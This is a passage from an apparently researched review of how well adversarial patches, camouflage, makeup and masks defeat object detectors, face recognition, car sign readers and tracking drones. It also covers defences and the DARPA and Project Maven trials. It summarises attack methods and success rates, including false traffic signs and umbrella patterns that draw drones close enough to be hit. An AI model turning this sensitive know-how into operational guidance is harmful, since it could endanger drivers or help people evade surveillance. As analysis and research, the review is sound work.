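Field trials are slow and costly, so most patch designers rely on simulated changes of light and angle. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested how closely such simulations match a real room. The researchers placed printed patches in or near a fixed scene containing a bottle, a cup, a plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They varied the size and angle of the patch and the light in the room, then imitated the same changes digitally.

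Changes of size and angle had broadly similar effects in the physical and digital tests, although the digital patch was stronger. The results differed more under coloured light. In one comparison, the detector's average precision was 0.40 in the room but 0.14 in the simulation, even though the team had trained a small neural network to find the closest match. The simulation there made the patch seem far more effective than it was.

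Digital tests also overstated how well the patch copes with changes in brightness. The printed patch stopped working when the image was overexposed, while the digital patch worked equally well at every brightness. The researchers had deliberately fixed the camera's exposure to cause overexposure, and a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically would be less affected. They repeated the light tests with a second camera to make sure the first had not caused the result.

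Woo and Lee cite a finding by Wei and others that a patch's reliability depends strongly on how each camera processes the raw image before a detector receives it. This adds to the difficulty of transferring patches between models, since a protester would need a pattern that works with an unknown camera as well as an unknown detector.

Researchers have mostly tested painted patterns for vehicles in simulators or on scale models. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped an entire Peugeot 307 in optimised camouflage. They parked it outdoors facing each of the four compass directions, photographed it from all sides at two distances and from a roof about two storeys up, and ran the pictures through several common detectors. The camouflage had a measurable effect, but a much weaker one than in simulation. Di and colleagues attribute the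 weaker effect to the transfer of the pattern, outdoor conditions and the robustness of the detectors.

Some of that loss is specific to their test. The pattern came from earlier work on a 1:24 scale model of a different car, so they had to enlarge it and fit it to the Peugeot panel by panel. An army with a hundred identical trucks could avoid this by computing a pattern for that truck, but the enemy would then have a hundred examples of the same pattern to photograph and train on.

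This result looks less favorable to camouflage than Du and colleagues' street results do to roof patches, but the two may both be right because the tests differed. Du and colleagues attacked one detector that they knew completely, from nearly overhead, in a place they had photographed beforehand. Di and colleagues tested their wrapped car on more than one detector, and a wrap has to work from every side, so their conditions are closer to those of a real attack.

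### Who took part

In a 2020 audit, Albert and colleagues examined how seven papers tested wearable items on people. Three papers tested patches or T-shirts against person detectors, and the other four tested caps or glasses. One paper did not state how many people took part, and the other six had one, one, three, five, five and ten participants. Four gave no information on participants' age, gender or race, and none discussed how the researchers obtained consent.

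The auditors wrote to some of the researchers and learned that many had tested on themselves, friends or colleagues. The clothing tests rarely varied the wearers' height and weight or how they wore the item. A shirt that news outlets had celebrated as an invisibility cloak had only one wearer in its physical test.

Several of the auditors had heard from activists who wanted to use the techniques in dangerous situations, so these gaps matter outside universities. An activist who trusts a shirt because it worked when one graduate student wore it in a corridor may take risks she would otherwise avoid.

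Experiments since the audit, together with the one on cars, compare as follows:

| Experiment | Who or what the researchers filmed | Distance | Comparison pattern in the physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Three cars | About 40 and 60 m | None |
| Niu and colleagues | One person in the main test | 3 to 5 m | Plain white |
| Bagley and colleagues | Six cut-outs, plus an unstated number of people | 2 to 9 m for the cut-outs | Blank screen and random noise |
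| Long and colleagues | An unstated number of wearers | Up to 30 m and beyond | None |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | An unstated number of volunteers | 0.5 to 1.5 m | None |

Reporting on participants has improved little. Three of the four teams that filmed people do not state how many there were, and only Bagley and colleagues report informed consent. The tests have become somewhat better. Two teams included a comparison pattern, which is needed to separate the effect of the optimisation from the effect of wearing something odd. Bagley and colleagues' cut-outs allow patches to be compared fairly, but for the same reason they do not show how a patch would perform on a heavy man in a loose coat.

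The experiments above all fall well short of a test that would not be especially difficult to run. Thirty people of different builds could walk past several ordinary surveillance cameras, wearing in turn the optimised pattern, a random pattern of similar colours, and their own clothes. The researchers would run a detector that was not used to design the optimised pattern, and count the walks in which it never detected the wearer on any camera.

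### Training detectors to resist patches

The defender could not respond to the attack in any of the physical tests. In practice, a detector's owner who learns about a patch can retrain the detector on it. Niu and colleagues expect retraining on their patterns to make a night detector more robust, but they did not try it.

Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *PBCAT* (2025), tested a more general form of adversarial training. Training only on small patches gives poor protection against clothing with a pattern all over it, but they found that enlarging the training patches made the detector worse, probably because a large patch destroys too much of the object. Their program therefore adds strong patterns to small areas of each training image where the detector is most sensitive, and imperceptible noise to the whole image.

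Li and colleagues tested their defence on two published clothing patterns, one of which resembles ordinary camouflage. A Faster R-CNN detector trained with the defence kept an average precision of 60.2% against one pattern, 29.7 percentage points better than the best earlier defence, and 56.4% against the other. The detector had not been trained on either pattern, which is encouraging for a defender who does not know which patterns people will wear.

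The tests assumed a well-informed attacker who recomputes the pattern against the hardened detector. Many simpler defences fail against such an attacker. Some look for a suspicious area in the image and blank it out before detection, but an attacker who knows how the search works can design a pattern that escapes it. A simpler defence may be enough against a protester, who doesn't know which defence a police supplier uses and so cannot recompute a pattern against it. An army has more need of a hardened detector if its enemy recovers its drones and can study them.

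Adversarial training used to take much more computation than normal training because the program has to compute new attacks throughout. Li and colleagues bring the computation close to that of normal training by reusing calculations that normal training already requires and starting from a network that someone else has hardened. But hardened models often lose some accuracy on ordinary images. A police force using one would have more missed or false detections every day, in exchange for protection against clothing that hardly anyone wears. It might reasonably wait until patches became common before using a hardened model.

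Tests of the defence have some of the same gaps as tests of the attacks. Li and colleagues tested it on collections of photographs and synthetic images, and left out the YOLO family, which most of the patches above target. *Defense That Attacks* found that patterns computed against hardened classifiers transfer better to other models. If this also holds for detectors, publishing a hardened detector could help attackers.

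Video offers a defence that may need no retraining. Woo and Lee suggest checking whether detections are consistent from frame to frame, because a patch that suppresses a car in single images may still leave odd traces over a sequence. For example, a car that vanishes in the middle of an empty street and reappears two seconds later is suspicious. Printed patches perform erratically, and their intermittent failures would cause this kind of flicker and help reveal their wearers.

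## Experiments on face recognition with makeup, glasses and masks

*CV Dazzle*, the best-known disguise against cameras, began in 2010 as the artist Adam Harvey's master's thesis at New York University. It describes makeup and hairstyles meant to stop software from finding a face at all.

### CV Dazzle and an older way of finding faces

Harvey designed his first looks to evade the Viola-Jones detector, which security companies widely used at the time. The detector moves a window across the image and compares the brightness of neighbouring areas inside it. On most faces, for example, the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose. The detector reports a face in a window only if the window passes all 20 to 25 stages of these comparisons.

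For CV Dazzle, Harvey ran a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies its best attempts and keeps the improvements, to find what the detector responded to most strongly. Working with a hairdresser, he then designed makeup and hair by hand to reverse the light and dark areas the detector expected.

Harvey tested five looks against four versions of the detector, and the looks prevented detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. The tests used still photographs with the pose and lighting of a passport picture. He warns that overhead or more direct light would move the shadows and change the result.

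Today's face detectors are convolutional neural networks, which learn what faces look like from large collections of photographs. They do not rely on a short, fixed list of brightness tests, so reversing the contrast around the eyes does not by itself hide a face. Recognition is hard to disrupt for a similar reason. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Camouflage* that modern recognition models use information from the whole face and cope well when its most informative parts are obscured.

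Harvey agrees that the first five CV Dazzle looks are obsolete. He says that security systems dropped Viola-Jones between about 2013 and 2016, and that he has advised against using these looks since 2016. He regards CV Dazzle as a method rather than a particular pattern, and in 2020 he published two new looks designed against convolutional networks. His table of results covers only the first five. People who wear the old looks at demonstrations often hope to defeat face recognition, but Harvey did not design them for that.

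Harvey also tried to create false targets. His HyperFace fabric carried a pattern that the Viola-Jones detector read as many faces. He describes it as a decoy for that one detector and says it does not make the wearer invisible.

### Hiding a face from current detectors

Convolutional detectors have their own weaknesses. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, looked for them without knowing anything about the products they planned to test. They computed face-worn patches against several public detectors at once because they expected different detectors to rely on similar parts of a face. Using several detectors helped the patches work on detectors that were not part of the calculation. At 60 centimetres, adding a second public detector improved success by 40%, and adding a third by another 12%.

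Seventeen people took part. The researchers tried the patches as a black-box attack on the camera apps of four phones and a laptop, a photo editor, the Alipay payment app, and a commercial surveillance camera with a temperature sensor. All of these systems detected bare faces and faces with random patches, but none detected faces with the computed patches.

The evidence for these products is example pictures and a statement that the results were consistent. The success rates were measured on two public research detectors, with 200 photographs at each distance. The highest was 97.5%, at 60 centimetres. At that rate, a wearer would stay hidden in all of 20 independent pictures only about 60% of the time.

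Ma and colleagues took no measurements beyond 90 centimetres, a realistic distance for a phone or a door terminal but not for a police camera. Three of the six newer detectors they tested found patched faces more easily as the distance grew, probably because the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. Smaller patches were much less effective, and the researchers acknowledge that people may notice the patches that work.

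Avoiding face detection lets a person walk past a street camera unrecognized, but it does not let them pay from someone else's account. Alipay responded to the patches by reporting that it could find no face.

### Glasses and a hat

Attacks on face recognition leave the face detectable but try to stop the system from matching it to its owner. In 2016, Sharif and others printed computed patterns on glossy paper and fixed them to ordinary glasses frames. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a windowless room, at a fixed distance from one camera and with neutral expressions. The team had full access to the two models it attacked, having trained one to tell apart ten people and the other 143.

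Each wearer tried to fool both models. In four of the six pairings of wearer and model, the model misidentified the wearer in every photograph, and in a fifth it did so in 97% of them. In the sixth it never did so until the team enlarged the frames, which raised the success rate to 80%. That wearer was the only person in the smaller model's training photographs who wore glasses, so the model may have tended to identify anyone in glasses as him. Posing as a particular person was less reliable, working in every photograph for two pairings and in about one in six for two others.

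A model that recognises ten people is a poor substitute for a police system that searches thousands of stored faces. The experiment also did not include a physical test of random frames. When the team pasted randomly coloured glasses onto photographs and submitted the images to Face++, a commercial service, several fooled it immediately.

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, criticised the earlier work for keeping the light, angle and background fixed. They tested printed stickers on a hat worn by ten people aged five to 36. They computed a separate sticker for each person with full access to ArcFace, a public recognition model that scores the similarity of two faces up to a maximum of 1. In most cases the sticker lowered the wearer's similarity score by more than 0.5 compared with the same hat without it.

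The researchers declined to give a success rate because it would depend on the threshold for a match. For ArcFace, they put suitable thresholds between 0.328 and 0.823, depending on how many false matches the system's owner accepts. As a rough estimate from their scores, nine of the ten people would have gone unmatched even at the lowest of those thresholds, since only one scored above 0.2 with the sticker on.

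Those scores came from full-face photographs in uniform light. Komkov and Petiushko then photographed four of the people again with their heads tilted or turned and in different light. The scores rose, though the stickers still had an effect, and they cautioned that the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The stickers were also less effective against other public models. As with the glasses, nobody wore a random pattern for comparison.

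### Makeup computed for one face

Printed glasses and hats look odd, and a guard can ask people to take them off. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues tried to evade face recognition with makeup that would not attract attention.

The researchers used a program to calculate which parts of a person's photograph most influenced the output of FaceNet, a public face recognition model. They added ordinary-looking digital makeup to those parts and repeated the process until FaceNet no longer recognised the person. A makeup artist then copied the result onto the person's real face. The researchers tested the makeup against the same version of ArcFace as in the hat sticker experiment. They had not used ArcFace in the calculation, so this tested whether the attack transferred to a different model.

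Ten women and ten men, aged 20 to 28, each walked down a corridor past two cameras three times, once without makeup, once with computed makeup and once with random makeup of similar or greater intensity. The system held photographs of all 20 participants and thousands of other people from a public collection. Of the frames in which the software detected a face, it recognised the person in 47.57% without makeup, 33.73% with random makeup and 1.22% with computed makeup.

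The researchers required seven recognised frames for an alert, so random makeup seems less useful than the average recognition rates suggest. If a walk produced 100 frames with a detectable face, those rates would give about 48 recognised frames without makeup, 34 with random makeup and one with computed makeup. Random makeup would remove nearly a third of the matches but still leave almost five times as many as required for an alert.

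The effect of random makeup varied from person to person. For one woman, random makeup raised the recognition rate from 50% to 54%, while computed makeup lowered it to 5%. Random makeup added digitally to still photographs never prevented a match.

These are the strongest physical results for any disguise that looks normal, and the experiment had the right comparisons. It had 20 participants, twice as many as any of the wearable-attack papers examined in the 2020 audit. But each wearer needed a personal calculation and a makeup artist, and the researchers tested only one target model in one corridor.

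### One pattern for everyone

Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for a pattern that anyone could paint on without having to calculate their own. They optimised simple geometric designs against public models and painted the best ones on 20 people, which took five to ten minutes per face. The participants also wore a random pattern for comparison. The team took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, and used ten public models to judge whether photographs showed the same person.

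| Test | No makeup | Random pattern | Best computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guetta and colleagues, ArcFace, corridor video | 47.6% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, average of ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, most affected model | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues, a 100-layer relative of that ArcFace model | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |

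The percentages are recognition rates, so lower figures mean a better disguise. The first row gives a percentage of video frames, and the others give percentages of comparisons between photographs.

Different test conditions explain much of the gap between the rates of 1.2% and 95% for two closely related models. Guetta and colleagues fitted the makeup to each face, and their corridor video was difficult enough that the model missed the person in half the frames even without makeup. Borsukiewicz and colleagues took high-quality photographs in steady light, photographing each person on a single day. They also set each model's threshold using the same participants without paint. The paint moved the similarity scores towards the threshold but often not past it. The same shift might have been enough to cross the threshold in a poorly lit corridor.

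Makeup should therefore be most effective against face recognition when the camera captures poor-quality images, but the image-quality check that British Transport Police use would discard many of those frames.

Simulation again overstated how well the disguise worked. Before painting anyone, the team used an image generator to add the patterns to photographs, and the best pattern reduced average recognition to 26%. With the same pattern painted on real faces, average recognition was 80%. It was still the most effective pattern, so the simulation was better at predicting which pattern would work best than how well it would work.

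Researchers do not appear to have published any controlled test in 2025 or 2026 of makeup on a current commercial face recognition system. All ten models in the 2026 experiment were public. The evidence on commercial systems consists of a few anecdotes about phones. Several of Borsukiewicz and colleagues' participants said they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing the paint. Digital Trends' *‘Dazzle’ makeup won’t trick facial recognition. Here’s what experts say will* describes a makeup artist who defeated Face ID in 2020 on her fifth attempt, after adding stick-on gems. Phone makers have good reason to reject doubtful matches, because letting in a thief is worse than making the owner type a code, so a failed unlock is weak evidence that police software would miss the same person.

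In Dazed's *Can anti-face make-up help you evade AI surveillance?* (2025), David Noever of the defence contractor PeopleTec says that subtle shading can be enough to disrupt the measurements that face recognition depends on. His colleague Samantha Noever adds that it is hard to hide the key points of a face without noticeable makeup.

### Plain masks

Harvey wrote in 2020, "You can just wear a mask now," and told Dazed in 2025 that blocking face recognition with a mask, bandana or other covering was "somewhat trivial". Borsukiewicz and colleagues also say that covering the face would usually give "simpler and stronger anonymity" than their patterns, although they did not test this.

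The pandemic led NIST to test masks on a far larger scale than anyone has tested makeup. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) ran 89 algorithms, most of them from companies, on 6.2 million images of a million people. They drew masks digitally on photographs from US border crossings and compared each with an unmasked photograph from the same person's application for an immigration benefit. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it accepted no more than one stranger in 100,000, then counted how often it rejected the right person.

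In NIST's tests, the best algorithms rejected the right person about 0.3% of the time without masks. With the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face, that rate rose to about 5%. Many algorithms that did well on bare faces failed 20% to 50% of the time on masked ones. None of the algorithms' developers had expected NIST to test their software on masked faces.

Face recognition developers adapted to masks within months. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) adds 65 algorithms submitted to NIST since mid-March 2020. The median error rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than before, and some developers had cut their error rates to a tenth of their earlier level. The best algorithms now failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, about as often as the best had failed on bare faces in mid-2017. Others still failed on 10% to 40% of masked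 faces.

The newest figures come from *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a summary of NIST's results as of December 2023 by Neurotechnology, which came third in the tests. The best of 263 submissions failed on 0.60% of masked faces and 0.13% of bare ones, at a threshold ten times stricter than in 2020. Comparison with 2020 is rough because the two sets of figures may not cover the same mask shapes, but the best algorithm in 2023 failed on masked faces only about twice as often as the best in 2020 failed on bare ones.

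Developers had a strong incentive to make face recognition work on masked people, because nearly all their customers suddenly had to deal with crowds wearing masks. Computed makeup and clothing with adversarial patterns are still too rare to create a similar incentive.

In 2020, experts disagreed about how well face recognition worked on masked faces. Anil Jain of Michigan State University told Digital Trends that a mask or bandana would throw off most face recognition systems. Christian Rathgeb of Hochschule Darmstadt said that deep-learning systems were highly robust to masking. NIST's later results support Rathgeb, at least for the best algorithms and people who are trying to be recognised. The travellers in the border photographs mostly looked at the camera, and the masks left their eyes uncovered. Ngan and colleagues did not test sunglasses, real masks or people who kept their heads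 down.

When both the stored photograph and the new one showed masks, most algorithms matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often at the same threshold. A watchlist photograph of a masked suspect could therefore produce false matches with other masked people.

### One stored face or thousands

NIST's masked-face tests were one-to-one checks, in which software compares a face with a single stored photograph, as at a passport gate. Gallery searches are more relevant to someone trying to stay anonymous in a crowd. That person has not claimed an identity, so the police have to compare their face with every face on a watchlist or in a database.

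The chance of a false match grows with the number of faces in the gallery, as the chance of a false target grows with the number of frames. NIST's 2020 setting allowed one false match per 100,000 comparisons. With London's watchlist of about 17,000 people, that setting would trigger an alert for roughly 16% of innocent passers-by, if the comparisons were independent. The Metropolitan Police scanned 3 million faces in a year, which would have produced nearly half a million false alerts at that rate, but the force reported ten. If its software compared every face with the whole list, that is about one false alert per five billion comparisons.

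London's threshold must therefore be much stricter than the one in NIST's test, even allowing for differences in the software and the photographs. A stricter threshold also rejects more genuine matches, so masks and makeup should cause more misses on a street than one-to-one results suggest. Borsukiewicz and colleagues make a similar prediction for searches of very large galleries, where more people resemble one another. They did not test it, and NIST's masked-face reports measured only one-to-one checks. The closest test is the corridor experiment by Guetta and colleagues, which used live video and thousands of stored faces, but its makeup was far more elaborate than most people could manage.

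Investigators can also search a gallery after the event. Digital Trends describes them cropping a face from a picture and running it against a database, such as a collection of mugshots. If the software returns a ranked list of candidates, a disguise has to push the right person far enough down the list that nobody checks them. With the hat stickers, the wearer's own photograph nearly always ranked below that of at least one of 1,000 strangers, but it might still have been in the top 20.

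A search can also identify someone only if the database contains their photograph. A person with no criminal record will not be in a mugshot database but may be in that of Clearview AI, a company that gathers photographs from social media. Investigators can also choose which picture to search. If makeup prevents recognition in 98% of frames, they can use one from the other 2%, and a bystander may have photographed a mask wearer before the mask went on.

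## Trials on commercial products and military prototypes

Tests on cars are the best measurement so far of whether published patterns transfer to finished products, because outsiders can rent a car but can rarely test a police camera network. Many new cars read road signs with an object detector, and the dashboard shows whether it has recognised the sign. The manufacturer keeps the model and its settings secret, as a police supplier does. However, a flat metal sign is much easier to cover with a pattern than a walking person is.

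### Thirty attempts to hide a road sign

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They then searched for published methods of hiding road signs from AI models and found three that had worked, in physical tests, on models other than those used to develop them. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the methods with the inventors' advice. On research models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better.

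The team computed each method's pattern against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six attacks for each type of sign. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, so there were 30 combinations. On sunny afternoons, the researchers put the signs on the roof of an empty car park and drove towards them at 5 miles an hour from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

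The attack worked all three times in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar research models.

Both successes were against the same car's stop sign reader, and neither method hid a speed limit sign from that car. Results on research models did not predict which method would work on a product. The method with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial car. One of the methods that worked had a rate of only 18.9%. Each successful method also worked only when the team computed it against one of the two public detectors. An attacker who owned the same car could try all six patterns and keep the one that worked, but someone facing a police camera cannot test patterns on it beforehand.

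The success rate fell from 51.6% to 6.67% partly because it was measured differently. The original papers generally averaged success over video frames, whereas on the road the pattern had to keep working for a whole approach. Driving slowly probably made that harder, because covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles an hour but less than five seconds at 25.

Three runs are also weak evidence about any single combination, because a pattern that worked 30% of the time would still fail all three about a third of the time. But 84 failures in 84 runs would be extremely unlikely if many of the patterns worked that often. Wang and colleagues say they could not do many more runs because the light would have changed too much during the day.

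### Cars that remember a sign

To test the cars' memory, Wang and colleagues parked each one, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the hidden sign in every run. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and a stop sign stayed on the display until then. These cars seem to store the sign's position until they pass it, whereas an ordinary tracker drops a lost object within a few seconds.

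If a car remembers the signs it has recognised, a hiding pattern fails when the car recognises the sign for even a second or so. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks on this basis, some with success rates of about 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model. One published refinement raised the average success of a false sign by 22%, but it made almost no difference against a system with memory, because the simpler version already succeeded 98.2% of the time.

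Wang and colleagues' results give only weak support to their suggestion that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed on the cars. The one car without memory recognised the sign in every attack, and the one car that sometimes missed it has memory. Poor transfer would explain the failures at least as well. Memory should matter more for a pattern that transfers well enough to work in most frames but not all.

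### Signs that are not there

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to make cars detect traffic signs that do not exist. The method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce pictures that look like posters or street art to people but that a detector classifies as a particular sign. The team tested it on cars from two leading brands, using a false 5 km/h speed limit and a false warning of children crossing. They drove each car past the images ten times per arrangement, moving it away between runs to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

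This is what one would expect if creating false targets is easier than hiding real ones, but the difference between 97% and 6.67% doesn't measure how much easier, because the cars, signs and methods all differed and DiffSign transferred unusually well between research models. In digital tests, DiffSign succeeded 82.7% of the time on average across eight detectors. An older false-sign method averaged 17.0%, although it succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector its inventors had used to compute it.

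DiffSign probably transfers well because its pictures keep some features of a real sign. When the researchers left the lettering out of pictures of stop signs, detectors still reported a stop sign 82% of the time, but only 19% of people did. Leaving out the usual shape or colour reduced detection more. Like the plywood launcher, the pictures copy features of the real object, but they do not have to look right to a person.

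A false detection may still come too late for a car to act on it. In a driving simulator, DiffSign made the car stop in all ten runs. The older false signs never did, because the detector recognised them only at close range, when the car had too little time to react.

The 97% figure comes from a single sunny afternoon, and the team does not report driving past an ordinary poster for comparison. In outdoor tests on a research detector, the false stop sign's success rate fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, including Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, worked on both car studies and the drone study described next. This overlap makes the methods easier to compare, but it also means the three studies are not independent.

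### Drones that follow a person

The closest thing to a public trial on a surveillance product involves consumer drones that follow and film people. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports that some US police departments also use drones that can follow people. The operator selects a person, and the tracker stores a picture of that person and looks for the best match in each new frame. The drone uses the size of the box around the match to estimate how far away the person is, so it flies closer if the box shrinks.

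Xie and colleagues printed computed patterns on umbrellas to make the tracker settle on a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. In an idealised version of this system, suppose the height of the box shrinks to a fraction s of what it was. The drone restores the original size by moving from its original distance, d₀, to

d = s · d₀

If the tracker's box shrinks to half its height, a drone following at 12 metres comes in to 6. This works only if the drone keeps tracking the umbrella, so the aim is the opposite of hiding. Xie and colleagues chose this approach because an operator can reselect a target that the drone has lost, whereas someone can catch a nearby drone in a net or knock it down. They point out that the drone could belong to a stalker as well as to a police force.

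The researchers first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, which ran four tracking models they knew completely. For safety, someone carried the drone by hand towards the umbrella until the shrunken tracking box was back to its original size. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres.

Every run ended within 9 metres, which the team took as the range of a net gun, but some runs also started within that range. If the starting points were a metre apart, four of the seven were already close enough. The results at half a metre are more convincing. The team designed some patterns to keep shrinking the box as the drone approached. These brought the drone within half a metre in every run on the two models they were made for, while the simpler patterns never brought it that close. However, the drone was carried by hand, so it could not drift in the wind, overshoot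 or stop itself for safety.

The team then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 flights | 3 flights | 0 flights |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 6 flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already within range | Already within range | 8 flights |

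Xie and colleagues counted a drone as crashed once it came within half a metre, because the person could then hit it with the umbrella. The two lighter drones crashed in 60% and 80% of flights, but they follow people so closely that the umbrella only had to draw them in by about a metre and a half. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, perhaps because it checks the state of its tracker more thoroughly. These rates are very uncertain, since six crashes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and no crashes in ten with a rate as high as about 30%.

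Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests, so covering part of the body does not explain the result. Colour and brightness don't explain it either, because an umbrella with a similar range of brightness to the working pattern also failed. Neither car study had such good controls.

The pattern that later worked on the commercial drones was not designed to keep shrinking the box. In digital tests on unfamiliar tracking models, it had the highest average success rate, 18.2%. The patterns that were designed to do this averaged only 4.0%, and the simpler ones averaged 13.1%. These rates look low partly because they are averaged over strict and lenient definitions of success. But they suggest that tuning a pattern closely to one model can make it worse on others, so the 100% results on the hand-carried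 drone are a poor guide to results on a commercial one. The successful pattern also resembled the kind of target the tracker looks for, which may have helped it transfer in the same way as DiffSign's pictures.

None of this would protect anyone from an attack drone, which is already flying towards its target.

### A defence that reacts to ordinary umbrellas

A drone could check whether its tracker's output makes sense. Xie and colleagues tried several published checks of this kind on video. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the movement of the tracker's box over the last ten frames does not look like a pedestrian's. VOGUES compares the box with the output of a separate object detector and also examines the person's posture.

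Xie and colleagues also made a version of their patterns designed to evade each check. These are the average alarm rates across four tracking models:

| What the person carried | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Umbrella with the basic pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Umbrella with a pattern designed to evade the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

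The VOGUES defence seems to work well until it is tested on ordinary umbrellas. On average, it raised more alarms over these than over the patterns designed to evade it, so an alarm would be slight evidence that the umbrella was harmless. A drone that stopped following at every alarm would often lose people carrying ordinary umbrellas, which would not have stopped it without the defence. Passing each alarm to a human operator would avoid this, but on a rainy day the alarms would take up nearly all of the operator's time. Making the check less sensitive would reduce false alarms but also let more of the patterned umbrellas through.

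This score may understate how well VOGUES works. Its inventors designed it for systems that track several objects at once, so Xie and colleagues had to adapt it. They also had to rebuild one component that the inventors had not released. The evasive patterns required full knowledge of the tracking model, and the team did not test them on the commercial drones.

PercepGuard did much better against the basic pattern, which weak actors are more likely to use because they cannot tailor a pattern to the defence. It would be useful if it did not mistake ordinary umbrellas for attacks, but the team gives no figure for that.

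### Marines in front of a prototype

Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes the best-known military trial, as told to him by Phil Root, an official involved in it at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, the engineers challenged the Marines to touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected.

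All eight Marines approached the system without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Eight people is a small sample, but a system that could detect even 30% of such approaches would have had only about a 6% chance of missing all eight.

The system had learned to recognize walking Marines and very little else, so a somersaulting Marine was out of distribution. Niu and colleagues' retrained night detector had a similar weakness. Unlike most people trying to avoid a camera, the Marines also knew what was in the training data, because they had supplied it.

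More varied training would probably help the system detect people doing somersaults. The box is harder because a person inside it may not be visible at all, so the system would have to treat a moving box as suspicious, as a human guard does without any training. A guard could also have relied on sound, since according to Root, "You could hear them giggling the whole time."

Scharre told Task and Purpose that the trial did not show what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since then. The trial is good evidence that improvised disguises can defeat a prototype trained on a week of footage from one squad, but not that they defeat systems now in service.

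### Project Maven and the snow

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, has had a much longer trial in real operations. Reports of its early accuracy vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after its combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after a contractor helped them make some use of it.

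Both accounts could be accurate, because an accuracy figure may leave out false detections. If software finds 80 of 100 vehicles but also marks 100 other objects as vehicles, someone could call it 80% accurate, although 56% of its detections would be wrong.

In Somalia, the software also assessed each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The operators found this so distracting that they soon stopped using the software. The effect was much like that of a patch that works in only some frames, although nobody had tried to deceive the software.

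The most often quoted figures come from Bloomberg. Nordot reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and only 30% for Maven in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84% and 60% for objects in general and adds that Maven's training data came disproportionately from deserts.

Snow alone had therefore halved the system's success rate. To measure how well paint works against such a system in winter, testers would have to film an unpainted tank in the same snow. Otherwise, they would attribute the snow's effect to the paint.

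The 30% figure is also old. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. American staff gathered more satellite images and had the models retrained overnight, using the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. By May, according to Kraus, they were frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets. On their busiest day they sent 267. This shows how quickly an army with enough images and engineers can start to close a gap in its training data, though it does not establish how accurate the retrained models were.

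No newer public figure seems to have replaced the 30%. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 guide to the software platform that grew out of the project, the think tank CSIS says the platform's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS is referring to how efficiently the platform helps people choose and strike targets, and it gives no detection rate for snow or any other conditions.

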